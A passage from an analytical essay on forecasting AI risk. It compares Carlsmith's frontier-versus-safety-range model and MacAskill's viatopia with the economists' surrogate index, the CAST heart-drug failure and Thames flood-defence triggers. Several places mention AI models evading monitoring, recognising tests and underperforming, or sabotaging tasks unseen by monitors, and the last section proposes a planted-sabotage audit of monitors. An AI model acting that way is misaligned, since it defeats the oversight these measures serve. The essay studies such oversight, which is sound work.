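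Perplexity therefore measures one contribution to the capability frontier but does not directly measure the safety range. Two companies whose models have the same loss will have identical perplexity scores, even if only one company can reliably catch a misbehaving model. Evidence about the safety range would have to come from Altman and Brockman's required demonstration of safeguards.

Kaplan would also track a model's overall capability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. Overall capability measures the frontier better than loss does, and the effect on research helps forecast how fast the frontier will advance. Tracking the ability to evade monitoring comes closest to measuring the gap, because it tests a model's capability against a safeguard, but it covers only existing safeguards and models.

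Anthropic had already published related figures in September in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which covers how much AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its computing power. If AI speeds up safety research as much as it speeds up everything else, the gap may hold steady, but AI's share of the research doesn't show whether the speedup is equal.

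### Waystations

A *waystation* is an intermediate state worth aiming for because the rest of the path is easier from there. Carlsmith lists several:

- a global pause in frontier AI development
- enhanced human labour, for example from people whose brains someone has copied in software
- safe AI workers short of superintelligence, especially automated alignment researchers, which would help make more advanced systems safe
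- AI that helps countries negotiate, monitor and enforce a pause
- the ability to prove mathematically that an AI system has certain safety properties
- a large advance in understanding what happens inside AI systems
- a powerful international coalition that takes safety seriously
- mutual deterrence, in which countries sabotage each other's dangerous AI projects or threaten to
- a worldwide ban on particular kinds of AI, such as autonomous general agents
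- much better forecasting of AI risks

Carlsmith considers a waystation good if it is clear why the path becomes much easier from there. A global pause meets this test only if people have a plan for using the time. As Carlsmith understands it, the leaders of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies AI risk, plan to pause first and then develop enhanced human labour. Automated alignment researchers meet the test more easily because their work would directly extend the safety range.

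However, the pause would be much easier to forecast than the safety of an automated alignment researcher. Forecasters could resolve the question "Will the United States and China both stop training larger models by 2030?" if it had a little more detail. Whether an automated alignment researcher is safe depends on whether it falls inside the safety range, which nobody can observe directly.

Once a pause has begun, whether to extend it depends on how fast the risk is falling. In Carlsmith's rough calculation, people face a 0.75% chance of dying each year, and civilisation faces a 0.1% yearly risk of existential catastrophe from causes other than AI. Even if safe superintelligence would remove both dangers, another year's delay is worthwhile if it cuts the risk from misaligned AI by at least somewhere between 0.1 and 1 percentage point. It would therefore be worth extending a pause that started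 at a 30% risk and lowered it by three points a year, but not one that started at 2% and made no progress.

### A place on the way to somewhere better

MacAskill thinks that avoiding disaster is too low a goal, but that nobody knows enough to describe the ideal society. His essay *Viatopia* (Forethought, 2026) uses the word *viatopia* for an intermediate stage in which society is "on track for a near-best future" even if nobody yet knows what that future would be. MacAskill argues that people can identify what would put humanity in a good position without agreeing on the final destination, just as a teenager can benefit from a good education without knowing what career they want.

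The idea of viatopia grew out of the *long reflection*, which MacAskill and the philosopher Toby Ord had promoted earlier. Humanity would first make itself safe from catastrophe and then take time to debate what makes a good life and a flourishing society. The long reflection is one possible form of viatopia.

MacAskill contrasts viatopia with utopianism, which means designing an ideal society and aiming for it. Past utopias often look terrible to later generations, and ours probably would too. He also contrasts it with fixing the most urgent problems one at a time, which Karl Popper called "piecemeal engineering" and the futurist Kevin Kelly calls "protopianism". MacAskill sees a lot of merit in this approach, but doubts that we can use it to set priorities when superintelligence brings many huge problems at once. For example, it doesn't settle whether to speed up AI to cure diseases or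 slow it down to improve security.

The essay gives a provisional list of features. Some are things that would help a society whatever it was aiming for, much as health and freedom of thought help a person:

- material abundance
- scientific knowledge and technological capability
- the ability to avoid war and other destructive competition
- the ability to benefit from trade
- very low catastrophic risk

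The others would help society steer toward a good outcome. They include keeping many futures possible, encouraging people to reflect on their values, and arranging public debate so that better arguments win over time. Decisions should help people achieve what they value, and the arrangement should be stable enough that nobody can easily overturn it.

MacAskill made the idea somewhat more concrete in an 80,000 Hours interview published in April, Wiblin's *Will MacAskill on why AI character matters even more than you think* (2026). He adds questions about who holds power, whether AIs and future generations are included, and when and how society should make its biggest decisions. He compares the task to the US Constitutional Convention, which set up a process for making decisions and left room for experiment. He also strongly favours spreading power widely, because any single ruler would probably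 have mistaken values and would hear too little disagreement to correct them.

### Measuring three of the features

Material abundance is the easiest feature on the list to measure, because statistical agencies already publish income per person, poverty rates and life expectancy. But we can't learn from these figures whether people would share the far greater wealth that superintelligence might create. Abundance looks like a good thing on MacAskill's list, while Bostrom left it unknown whether economic growth, one of the signposts, points toward a good or bad outcome. The two views are compatible, because a richer society may be better placed to choose its future, but getting rich faster may leave less time to prepare for dangerous technologies.

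Very low catastrophic risk is much harder to measure. Researchers can count laboratory accidents, nuclear near misses and AI incidents, but they can't get the probability of something that has never happened from those counts alone. Even a century of survival would be only weak evidence that the risk is very low. A civilisation with a 0.1% yearly risk of existential catastrophe has about a 90% chance of lasting that long, and one with a 1% yearly risk has about a 37% chance, so survival would favour the lower figure by only about 2.5 to 1.

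Researchers could test public debate by recording arguments about questions whose answers become known later, such as whether a medicine works, and checking whether the side with better evidence gained support. No such check exists for arguments about what makes a life good, the arguments that matter most to the long reflection. If people came to agree on a moral question, they might have been convinced by the best argument or by the most persuasive AI.

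### When "on track" restates the question

Viatopia is by definition a state on track for a near-best future, so determining whether a society has reached it requires a position forecast, which the definition can't provide.

MacAskill could reply that his list of features provides the practical guidance. "A diet that leads to a long life" is useless as a shopping list, but "vegetables, beans and less salt" is a good one. That reply is fair, but nutrition researchers can check their list by following thousands of people for decades, whereas MacAskill's features, like Bostrom's signposts, rest on argument. Carlsmith's model has a milder version of the problem. "Safely" also refers to an outcome, but a narrower one, and some failures of control will show up early in weaker systems.

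A critic might also expect well-regulated markets to do better than a target that philosophers design. Markets let people pursue different goals without first agreeing on a shared one, and companies that misjudge what people want lose money. MacAskill sees little reason to expect market and geopolitical forces to lead anywhere near the best possible future, but he doesn't give much evidence for this.

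The disagreement may be smaller than it looks. Abundance and trade are on MacAskill's list, so a well-regulated market economy could be part of viatopia. But someone has to decide what "well-regulated" means. Markets give companies little reason to prevent a catastrophe that would mostly harm other people, and future generations can't influence markets by buying things. The critic's strongest point is probably that a government pursuing the wrong goal can do more damage than a company doing the same.

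### One event, two readings

The two proposals can lead to different assessments of the same event. A treaty might, for example, stop frontier AI training worldwide and give one international agency control of every large data centre. In Carlsmith's model, the position improves because the frontier stops advancing while safety research continues. On MacAskill's list, the treaty reduces catastrophic risk and helps countries avoid destructive competition, but it also concentrates power and may leave fewer futures possible. The list has no weights, so we can't use it to decide whether the treaty is an improvement overall.

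Carlsmith and MacAskill both recognise the conflict. Carlsmith's main concerns about international restraint include that it tends to concentrate power and could give ground to authoritarian governments. These problems are smaller when a single company uses up its lead on safety work.

MacAskill's colleagues at Forethought have explored how several countries might build advanced AI together, and he told Wiblin there is "a huge tension" between such a project and the wish to spread power. He prefers a joint project to one run by the United States alone, because any one democracy might become authoritarian but five are unlikely to all do so. Each country would also want the shared AI to refuse to help another member's leader seize power.

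Suppose each of the five member countries has an independent 20% chance of becoming authoritarian. There is then about a 1 in 3,000 chance that all of them do, but a 67% chance that at least one does. In practice, the risks probably aren't independent, since the same technology could help leaders seize power in several countries at once. Whether the project is safer than a national one therefore depends largely on whether a single authoritarian member could take it over.

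## Estimating long-term effects from early results: the surrogate index in economics

Bostrom had no finished games from which to learn the weights of his signposts, whereas economists sometimes have records of long-term outcomes. Someone who runs a job-training programme today can't wait nine years to find out whether it worked, but old records may show how other workers with similar early results fared over nine years. In *The Surrogate Index*, Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025) use such records to estimate long-term effects from early results. A *surrogate* is an early outcome that stands in for a late one, as when cancer researchers measure tumour size instead of waiting to see how long patients live. The *surrogate index* combines several surrogates into one prediction of the late outcome.

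### From early outcomes to a late one

Bernard, Lee and Wang (2023), in *Estimating long-term treatment effects without long-term outcome data*, explain the method with a cash grant to parents of eight-year-olds. Researchers choose the parents at random and want to know whether the grant will help the children finish high school at 18. The children are only ten so far, so the researchers know their school enrolment, test scores and height. A second dataset follows other children from ten to 18, and nobody needs to know whether those families received a grant. The researchers then take three steps:

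1. In the second dataset, fit a model that predicts graduation from the measurements at age ten.
2. Use that model to predict each trial child's chance of graduating.
3. Subtract the average prediction for the children without the grant from the average for the children with it.

In symbols, Y is the late outcome, S the early outcomes and X the characteristics people had before the treatment. W is 1 for people who get the treatment and 0 for everyone else. P shows which dataset a person belongs to: E for the experiment, O for the observational data. The surrogate index is

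μ(s, x) = E[Y | S = s, X = x, P = O]

which is the average late outcome among people in the observational data with early outcomes s and characteristics x. In a simple randomised trial, the estimated long-term effect is

τ = E[μ(S, X) | W = 1, P = E] − E[μ(S, X) | W = 0, P = E]

If the model is linear, this means multiplying the treatment's effect on each early outcome by that outcome's weight in the model, then adding the results. A chess program's evaluation function has the same form, but the weights here come from data on people.

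To illustrate the calculation with invented numbers, suppose that in the second dataset, being enrolled at age ten raises the predicted chance of graduating by 50 percentage points, each extra point on the test raises it by 0.4 percentage points, and height makes no difference. In the trial, the grant raises enrolment by 8 percentage points and the average test score by 5 points. The estimated effect on graduation is (50 × 0.08) + (0.4 × 5) = 6 percentage points.

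### What has to be true

The estimate is correct if three assumptions hold. The symbol ⊥ means "is statistically independent of", and the vertical bar means "given".

- **Unconfoundedness:** W ⊥ (Y(0), Y(1), S(0), S(1)) | X, P = E. Here Y(1) and S(1) are the outcomes a person would have with the treatment, and Y(0) and S(0) the outcomes without it. Among people with the same characteristics, who gets the treatment must have nothing to do with how well they would do either way. Random assignment guarantees this.
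- **Surrogacy:** W ⊥ Y | S, X, P = E. Once we know a person's early outcomes and characteristics, learning whether they got the treatment must give no further information about their late outcome.
- **Comparability:** P ⊥ Y | S, X. People with the same early outcomes and characteristics must go on to have the same late outcomes, on average and in their spread, in both datasets. The observational data must also include people whose early outcomes resemble those in the trial.

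Surrogacy can fail in two ways. First, the grant might affect graduation through something nobody measured. If it also makes children more confident, and this adds 3 percentage points, the true effect is 9 points rather than the estimated 6. Second, a hidden cause might affect both the early and the late outcome. Ambitious parents may keep their children in school at ten and also push them to graduate. If enrolment itself raises the graduation rate by only 30 points, and parental ambition accounts for the other 20, the true effect of the grant is (30 × 0.08) + 2 = 4.4 points. *The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) proposes a variant of the method for hidden causes of this kind.

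Researchers can't check the assumptions with the two datasets alone, because neither contains people whose treatment and late outcome are both known. They can still calculate how far off the estimate would be if surrogacy failed by a given amount. If the unmeasured routes add or subtract at most 3 points, the true effect of the grant lies between 3 and 9 points. The grant would be harmful only if those routes subtracted more than 6 points.

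### A job-training programme in California

Athey and colleagues tested the index on Greater Avenues to Independence (GAIN), a programme that helped welfare recipients in California find work in the 1980s. In Riverside, a randomised trial put 4,405 people in the programme and 1,040 in a control group. Over the nine years (36 quarters) of records, the programme raised the average quarterly employment rate by 6.4 percentage points.

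Athey and colleagues tested whether the early records would have been enough to estimate the long-term effect. They set aside the later results from Riverside and learned the weights from 13,725 people in Alameda, Los Angeles and San Diego, ignoring which of them had received training. The surrogates were employment, earnings and welfare payments in the first few quarters. For comparison, they also extrapolated by assuming that the average effect so far would continue.

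| Quarters of early data | Simple extrapolation (percentage points) | Surrogate index (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.9 | 1.1 |
| 3 | 10.4 | 4.2 |
| 6 | 11.7 | 6.1 |
| 12 | 10.8 | 6.5 |
| 24 | 8.5 | 6.4 |
| True nine-year effect | 6.4 | 6.4 |

With six quarters of data, the index came within 0.3 points of the true effect on employment. It estimated the effect on earnings at $239 a quarter, against a true $249. Simple extrapolation gave almost twice the true effect on employment because the programme helped most at the start and its benefits then faded. The index avoided most of this error because it used data from the other three places, where having a job early on predicted less employment over nine years than simple extrapolation assumes.

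The index also gave a more precise estimate than the direct one based on nine years of data. According to the paper's summary, the standard error, the usual measure of statistical uncertainty, was 35% smaller. The paper's table of employment results shows a larger reduction, from 1.2 points for the direct estimate to 0.6 for the six-quarter index. A person's employment over nine years depends on illness, local layoffs and much else unrelated to training, and the index leaves out most of this noise. But the smaller standard error doesn't account for the chance that one of the index's assumptions is false.

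Athey and colleagues could check both assumptions because the full records existed. Surrogacy held up well. After six quarters of early outcomes, knowing who had been in the programme changed the prediction by only 0.4 points, which could easily be chance. Comparability did not hold up well, since people in Riverside worked about 1.1 points less over the nine years than people elsewhere with the same early records. That gap is small but too large to put down to chance.

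The estimate still depended heavily on the assumptions. If we drop surrogacy and keep the other two, the six-quarter data fit any effect from −18.6 to +12.4 points. If we drop comparability instead, the range is −7.6 to +19.4. Someone unwilling to make either one of these assumptions could not tell whether the programme helped or harmed.

Athey and colleagues could tell that six quarters were enough only because they knew the nine-year result. An official with only one quarter of data would have estimated 1.1 points and could not have known that this was much too low. Athey and colleagues therefore propose a public library of surrogate indices that have matched long-term results in earlier studies. If six quarters of work records proved enough for many training programmes, an official could rely on six quarters of records for the next one with some confidence.

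### How the method has done since

*Estimating long-term treatment effects without long-term outcome data* (Bernard, 2020) was an early test of the surrogate index, using two trials in Bogotá that paid poor families when their children attended school. The index worked well for outcomes four or five years ahead but poorly for those ten years ahead, mainly because fewer early measurements were available for the longer forecast and the results depended heavily on having the right ones.

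Bernard, Lee and Wang later compared surrogate estimates with true results in nine trials from Latin America, South Asia and East Africa. The treatments included cash grants, deworming and psychotherapy, and the long-run outcomes came five to 20 years later. All ten versions of the method underestimated the effects on average, typically by about 0.05 standard deviations. (A standard deviation measures how much an outcome varies between people.) The average true effect was 0.105, so the estimates were about half as large as they should have been. The surrogate estimates were more precise, however, with standard errors about half as large as those from the long-run data.

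Bernard and colleagues suggest two reasons the surrogate estimates were too low. The treatments usually helped people through unmeasured routes as well as measured ones, so leaving out the unmeasured routes made the total effect look smaller. The models' predictions also tended to be close to the average for everyone, which narrowed the predicted difference between the treatment and control groups. Bernard and colleagues think a surrogate estimate could serve as a reasonable lower bound on a positive effect. That seems fair for treatments like these, but it depends on the effects through unmeasured routes having the same direction as those through measured ones.

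They expected the error to grow with the time between the last early measurement and the late outcome. It rose by 0.006 to 0.009 standard deviations for each extra year, but this could have been chance. The true increase may be steeper, because researchers are more likely to follow up a trial for many years if its early effects look likely to last, and those effects are easier to predict.

Models that predicted late outcomes better didn't reliably give more accurate estimates of the effect. The correlation between predicted and actual late outcomes ranged from 0.016 to 0.92 and had no clear relationship with the error in the estimated effect. For example, a family's wealth may predict graduation very well, but if the grant doesn't change wealth, we can't use wealth to estimate the grant's effect on graduation. So an indicator's record of predicting an outcome is poor evidence that we can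 use it to judge a policy.

These tests were also more favorable to the method than most real uses would be, because Bernard and colleagues trained the model on the control group of the same trial. That made the two datasets about as comparable as they could be.

Online companies have far more data, because they run thousands of *A/B tests*, which randomly show different versions of a product to different users. In *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2023) used 14 days of data from Netflix to estimate effects over 63 days. The average error was close to zero, and conclusions based on the estimates matched those based on the actual 63-day results about 95% of the time. That figure makes the method look somewhat better than it is, because about 79% of the 63-day results showed no significant effect, so always predicting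 "no effect" would have been right that often. Of the changes that the index would have recommended, 79% showed a significant benefit at 63 days. The index identified 65% of all the changes that had a significant benefit at 63 days, and it never recommended one that turned out to be significantly harmful.

*Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) tested a longer horizon. After the first month, surrogate estimates of an effect on 18 months of revenue were indistinguishable from the effect on actual revenue.

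*Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, August 2026) summarised what 26 experts from 15 online platforms and four universities had learned from such work. Most agreed that an effect rarely changes from good to bad over time. Most also agreed that a surrogate index generally works only for the kind of experiment that produced it, so an index learned from changes to notifications could be very misleading about changes to a ranking algorithm. An index can also stop working once people try to raise it. If users who are active after seven days tend to be active after 60, a team could send everyone a notification on day seven and raise that day's activity without keeping anyone active for longer.

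Facebook provided one of the exceptions in which the sign did change. It turned off several quality filters, including one against clickbait, for a random group of users. After a month those users were more active by most measures, but after two years they were less active than everyone else.

### Drugs that fixed the heartbeat

The best-known failure of a surrogate comes from medicine. Patients who have frequent irregular heartbeats after a heart attack have nearly four times the usual risk of dying from heart problems, so doctors expected suppressing the irregular beats to save lives. *Surrogate End Points in Clinical Trials*, by Fleming and DeMets, reports that the US Food and Drug Administration approved three drugs to suppress the beats in patients with life-threatening or severe symptoms. More than 200,000 Americans a year eventually took them, although no trial had yet tested whether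 they reduced deaths.

The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) randomly gave either a drug or a placebo to heart-attack patients whose irregular beats the drugs could suppress. After an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients (8.3%) on two of the drugs, encainide and flecainide, had died, compared with 26 of the 743 (3.5%) on placebo (Journal Watch, 1991). The researchers stopped this part of the trial early, and later results showed that the third drug, moricizine, also raised the risk of death.

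If suppressing the beats had removed the whole fourfold risk, the assumption behind a crude surrogate estimate, the death rate would have fallen from 3.5% to about 0.9%, but it more than doubled.

The surrogacy assumption failed. Random assignment ensured unconfoundedness, and the drugs had the intended effect on the heartbeat. But two patients with the same heart rhythm had different chances of survival if only one of them was taking the drug. Fleming and DeMets describe several ways this can happen. Irregular beats might be a sign of a damaged heart and not the cause of death, in which case suppressing them would do little good. The drugs might also kill patients through an unintended mechanism. Fleming and DeMets consider unintended mechanisms the most important general reason why surrogates fail, but they can only speculate about what happened in CAST.

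More data on untreated patients would not have helped, because even a perfect model of how their heartbeats predicted their survival would have missed any harm from the drugs themselves. The lower-bound argument fails here too, because the effect through the unmeasured route opposed the effect through the measured one and was larger.

A surrogate that works for one treatment also may not work for another. Fleming and DeMets cite an analysis of 50 trials of ways to lower cholesterol. On average, the treatments cut cholesterol by 10% and deaths from coronary heart disease by 9%, but deaths from other causes rose by 24% and total deaths by 1%. In a later trial, the drug simvastatin cut cholesterol by 25% and total deaths by 30%. Someone who knew only that a new treatment lowered cholesterol would not have known whether it would reduce total deaths.

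Doctors can make the opposite mistake, a failure of comparability, by applying a true long-term result too widely. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* argues that they extended the CAST result to patients with many other heart conditions, although the trial had enrolled only people who had had a heart attack within the previous two years.

### What could replace the missing dataset for AI

Researchers can't take even the first step for the long-run outcome of AI, because no dataset contains both the early signs and the final outcome. The third step is also difficult. A law such as the SAFE AI Act would apply to every frontier developer in the country, leaving no control group.

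A position forecast would need fewer assumptions than a policy evaluation, though. If Y is 1 for a good outcome and 0 for a bad one, the index μ(s, x) is itself a position forecast, the probability of a good outcome given what we can see now. Using it this way would require comparability but not surrogacy, because a sign can predict an outcome without causing it. Irregular heartbeats did predict death, but doctors were wrong to assume that treating them would improve survival. A government could make the same mistake by passing a law to improve an AI safety indicator and then assuming that the better number meant a good outcome had become more likely.

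Some questions about AI do allow the full method. Sigerson and colleagues note that chatbot companies may face the same problem as other online platforms when they adjust a model or its instructions. A company could randomly give users different versions, record their behaviour in the first week, and check six months later whether they had come to rely on the chatbot for decisions they used to make themselves. After enough of these experiments, it could learn which early signs to trust. But results from individual users of one product wouldn't show what happens when a whole society changes at once, or when a developer loses control of a system.

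Past technologies are a more ambitious substitute. In *Estimating the Long-Term Effects of Novel Treatments*, Battocchi, Dillon and colleagues (2021) work on a similar problem, in which researchers want to predict the long-term effects of a new treatment but have long-run data only for old ones. They assume that the long-term effect passes through measured short-term proxies. To apply this to AI, researchers would need the same early measurements for technologies such as nuclear power, aviation and genetic engineering. They might record how much developers spent on safety, how soon independent inspectors gained access, and how close the competition was.

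They would also need an outcome that differs between cases. Existential catastrophe doesn't, because no technology has caused one, so a model trained on these cases would predict survival whatever the early signs were. Deaths from accidents do vary, but a technology could have a low accident rate and still carry a small risk of something far worse. There are also few cases to learn from. Sigerson and colleagues note that learning an index purely from experiments takes at least as many long-run experiments as the index has components, and often many more for a precise answer. Ten or fifteen technologies, none of them a randomised experiment, could support only a very simple index.

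Comparability is the hardest requirement to meet. An advanced AI system might do research on its own successor, and might work out that it is being inspected and behave differently, neither of which a nuclear reactor, an airliner or a genetically modified crop can do. If those abilities matter, AI could do harm in ways that were absent from the past cases, much as the heart drugs did. I still expect such a dataset to be useful for narrower questions, such as whether early inspections tend to reduce accidents.

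The more practical substitute is an outcome a few years away, such as the number of serious AI incidents by 2030. Regulators could record the early signs for each developer now and count the incidents later. If they phased in outside audits by lottery, so that some developers started a year before others, they could also estimate the audits' effect. This would require a shared definition of a serious incident and equally thorough reporting from every developer. Otherwise, audited developers might seem more dangerous just because auditors found more of their incidents. It would also require many developers, and only a few work at the capability frontier. Including smaller developers would enlarge the sample, but their systems may fail in different ways.

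Even then, the weights might not stay accurate. The experts whom Sigerson and colleagues consulted warn that an outcome's early value can be a poor predictor of its later value when a company launches a new product or radically changes an old one. Similarly, a relationship between audits and incidents among 2026 models might not hold for 2029 models. Researchers could check this by testing each year's index on the next generation of models. A lack of early measurements weakened the ten-year forecasts in Bogotá, so it would help to record many early signs from the start, including some that don't look important yet.

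The remaining step is to link the intermediate outcome to the final one. Suppose a trial shows that audits cut the chance of a serious incident from 30% to 20%. If an incident would raise the probability of existential catastrophe by 5 percentage points, then audits lower that probability by 0.5 points by preventing incidents. But as Bostrom noted, a small disaster might prompt better safeguards. If an incident would instead lower the probability of existential catastrophe by 2 points, the same audits would raise it by 0.2 points. Even if the trial measured the fall in incidents accurately, it would give no evidence about which of these two figures is closer to the truth.

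## Planning with warning thresholds: flood defence on the Thames

Nobody knows how far the sea at London will rise by 2100, so the city's flood planners watch a few measurements instead of relying on a single estimate, and decide beforehand which reading should trigger which building work. They still need forecasts, but the urgent ones only have to cover the time the building work takes.

The Environment Agency, the public body that manages flood risk from England's main rivers and the sea, began work on the Thames Estuary 2100 plan in 2002. Its *TE2100 Plan* (2012) covers the tidal Thames from Teddington in west London to the sea. The Thames Barrier, a row of movable gates at Woolwich, has protected London since 1982. The gates close against storm tides, so the river walls upstream only have to keep out ordinary high tides. The walls downstream are higher because they have to keep out both.

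### From 90 centimetres to 2.7 metres

The plan assumes that the sea will rise 90 cm by 2100 but can be adapted to a rise of up to 2.7 m, according to the Environment Agency's *Thames Estuary 2100* (2021), a summary of the plan's first five-year review. The planners initially set the upper figure at a worst case of 4.2 m, then lowered it after more research.

The agency could have built for the worst case straight away. It rejected this as expensive and environmentally damaging, and warned that London might end up with a "white elephant" if the risk grew slowly. Instead it laid out several sequences of work. All of them begin with maintaining the existing defences and raising the downstream walls. After that, the agency could:

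- improve the existing barrier so that it can hold back higher storm tides
- let four areas of marsh fill with water during storm tides, which lowers the peak and postpones the improvements to the barrier
- build a new barrier further downstream
- build a barrier with locks and a second set of gates, which could close on ordinary high tides as well

In the 2012 plan, improving the barrier and replacing it require the same work until 2070. The more extreme sea-level scenario changed which long-term option looked best, but not what the agency needed to do in the first few decades, so it could start work without first choosing a long-term option.

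The Environment Agency's *Managing future flood risk and Thames Barrier* explains that to keep its options open, the agency will need rights to the land for every option until it chooses one, even though demand for land in the estuary is very high.

### How to set a trigger

In 2013, the Dutch water researcher Marjolijn Haasnoot and colleagues published a general method for this kind of planning, called *dynamic adaptive policy pathways*. A *tipping point* is the condition at which a policy stops meeting its objective, such as the sea level at which a wall no longer gives enough protection. A *trigger* is an earlier reading at which planners start on the next policy. To detect an approaching tipping point, planners monitor what Haasnoot calls signposts. Unlike Bostrom's signposts, these don't require a direction that is good for the long run.

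Planners then draw the policies as lines on a chart like a metro map. Stations mark where a policy reaches its tipping point and planners can switch to another. A cheap policy may be a poor choice if it later leaves them with nothing to switch to, for example because someone has built houses on the only site for a new barrier.

To see how planners find a trigger, suppose that a barrier will stop giving enough protection once the sea has risen another 40 cm, and that a replacement takes 30 years. If the sea rises 8 mm a year, the barrier will fail in 50 years, so work must start in 50 − 30 = 20 years. The sea will have risen 16 cm by then:

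trigger = tipping point − (rate of rise × lead time) = 40 − (0.8 × 30) = 16 cm

If the sea rises 10 mm a year instead, a trigger of 16 cm is too late. The remaining 24 cm will last only 24 years, leaving London without adequate protection for six years. A trigger for the faster rate would be 40 − 30 = 10 cm. If planners check the reading only every five years, they should allow for another five years of rise, which lowers the trigger to 5 cm. With a lower trigger, they may spend money years before they need to.

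### What the agency watches

The plan has ten indicators, including sea level, extreme water levels, river flows, the condition of the walls, how often the barrier closes, how many people and buildings are at risk, and public attitudes to flooding. Three thresholds set the main dates, and *An adaptation pathway in action* (2021) gives their values. Two of the thresholds apply to the water level that has a 0.1% chance of occurring in any year, measured above the national zero point for heights.

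| Step | Threshold | Date in 2012 plan | Date in 2023 update |
|---|---|---|---|
| First raising of downstream walls | 0.1% water level at Southend passes 5.24 m | 2040 | 2040 |
| First raising of upstream walls | Barrier closures average 50 a year | 2065 | 2050 |
| Choice of long-term option | Set by lead time | 2050 | 2040 |
| Long-term option in operation | 0.1% water level at the barrier passes 6.5 m | 2070 | 2070 |

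The agency limits closures because it can't maintain gates that are constantly in use. Higher walls upstream would let it leave the gates open on more tides.

According to the Environment Agency's *Taking an adaptive approach*, the agency checks the indicators every five years and updates the whole plan every ten. The checks have kept to schedule. The first, in 2016, did not change the dates. The second came in 2021, and the agency's *Thames Estuary 2100 (TE2100)* (2023) lists a summary of the third, added in August 2026.

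The Environment Agency's *Major updates to Thames Estuary 2100 from 2012 to 2023* describes the only full update so far. Two deadlines moved, each because of a different part of the subtraction. The upstream walls must be ready 15 years sooner because the agency now expects to reach 50 closures sooner. It had adopted a higher projection of sea-level rise and a higher starting level for ordinary tides, and it had a new simulation of future closures, described by Brand and Haigh, that includes tidal cycles and storm surges. The agency must also choose a long-term option earlier, because it now allows 30 years for planning, approval and construction instead of 20, while still expecting the present barrier to stop being good enough in 2070.

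The deadline for the downstream walls stayed at 2040, but the agency raised its estimate of the planning time from five years to between 10 and 15. Planning must therefore start between 2025 and 2030 instead of in 2035.

### Forecasts the plan still needs

Planners who use indicators still have to predict. The Environment Agency's ten-year monitoring review, *Thames Estuary 2100* (2021), found that the sea at Southend rose by about 1.4 mm a year between 1911 and 2018, but by 3.6 mm a year between 1990 and 2018. The agency now plans for a rise of 1.15 m between 1990 and 2100. About 10 cm of that had occurred by 2018, so the rest would require an average of nearly 13 mm a year, more than three times the recent rate. If that projection is right, planners who extended the recent trend would set their triggers far too late.

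Barrier closures are harder to interpret. The barrier closed 50 times in the year from mid-2013, mostly because of exceptional river flows. That matched the threshold, but the agency told Carbon Brief that the limit is an average over time, so a single bad year doesn't count as reaching it. Averaging helps prevent false alarms but delays real ones. If closures jumped from 5 a year to 50 and stayed there, a ten-year average would take ten years to reach 50.

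In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that the dates may have to move again. According to The Greenwich Wire (2026), senior agency officials have told ministers that the barrier may need replacing between 2050 and 2060, because it is closing more often than they expected. A new one could take as long as 30 years to build and cost at least £20 billion. Allowing 30 years for construction puts the decision date between 2020 and 2030, compared with the official 2040. If the barrier needs replacing by 2050, the decision date has already passed, and a replacement begun now could open six years late.

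The same report expects closures to reach 50 a year by 2035, 15 years before the deadline for the upstream walls. Rosanes, in *London flood insurance rests on a barrier that may fail sooner*, puts the total since 1982 at just over 221, or about five a year. The 2021 review found no statistically significant increase. An agency that waited for the annual count to approach 50 would have almost no warning, so even here the trigger has to depend partly on a model.

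### Why the method suits floods better than AI

Flood planners have a physical model that links the indicator to the harm. They may revise the starting levels, but they know that water higher than a wall will come over it. No similar calculation turns an AI system's test score into a probability of catastrophe, because that probability also depends on the safeguards, the users and what the system is trying to do. Researchers can get closer to such a calculation for narrow harms, such as by testing how much a model helps a novice plan a biological attack with its filters on.

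The sea also rises slowly compared with the pace of construction. At the recent rate, it would rise only 11 cm during the 30 years it might take to build a barrier. AI can advance much faster than legislation. Most of the SAFE AI Act would take 18 months to come into effect. If the tipping point had been a 70% score on ARC-AGI-3's standard harness, which OpenAI reached in November 2026, Congress would have had to pass the Act by May 2025, ten months before the benchmark launched. AI planners may therefore need to act before they have a suitable indicator.

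The third advantage is an agreed goal. The agency has divided the Thames estuary into 23 areas and published the policy for each. Agreement isn't complete, since the agency accepts a growing flood risk in some marshy areas where few people live. On AI, people who want to avoid existential catastrophe and people who want an excellent future may disagree about whether a trigger should lead to strict, lasting controls.

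A further problem with AI is that developers and models can react to being measured. Setting a threshold doesn't affect the sea level, but a developer can train a model in ways that keep its score low, and a model might recognise a test and underperform. People do react to flood defences, though. The number of homes in the plan's area grew by 17% between 2009 and 2021, so a failure would now do more damage.

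### Capability thresholds in developers' frameworks

The nearest AI equivalent is the safety framework, a document in which a developer ties specific safeguards to specific levels of capability. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework tracks biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI self-improvement. A model that reaches the "High" level in one of these areas needs adequate safeguards before release, and one that reaches "Critical" also needs them during development. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy introduced tiered security and deployment standards, with stricter ones for a model that could significantly help someone with basic technical training make a weapon of mass destruction.

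Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework comes closest to the Thames method because it separates the tipping point from the trigger. The company defines "critical capability levels" and runs early-warning tests with an alert threshold set below them. The alert should go off if a model might reach the critical level before the next round of tests. This margin serves the same purpose as the five-year allowance in the flood example, but covers a shorter interval.

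These triggers are mostly capabilities, so they track the frontier rather than the safety range. The developer assesses its safeguards only after a trigger is reached, to decide whether they are good enough for that level. If a company's monitoring got worse while its models stayed the same, it would cross no capability threshold, even though its position had worsened.

### A trigger based on position

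In Carlsmith's terms, a position trigger would respond to the gap between the frontier and the top of the safety range. In the earlier example, the gap was 10 points and shrank by 4 a year. If a new safeguard takes 18 months to install, the gap will shrink by 6 points during that time, so work should start when the gap falls to 6, a year from now. But forecasters in that example could only estimate that the gap was between −5 and 25 points, which is too imprecise for a trigger of 6 to be of any use.

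A measurable stand-in would have to compare a capability with a safeguard. For example, auditors could secretly plant 200 attempts at sabotage among the tasks of a company's AI agents each quarter and count how many the company's monitors catch. The company could commit to stop running those agents without human review if the share caught fell below 90%. The trigger would go off if the agents got better at hiding sabotage or the monitors got worse. The test would still miss kinds of sabotage that the auditors hadn't thought of.

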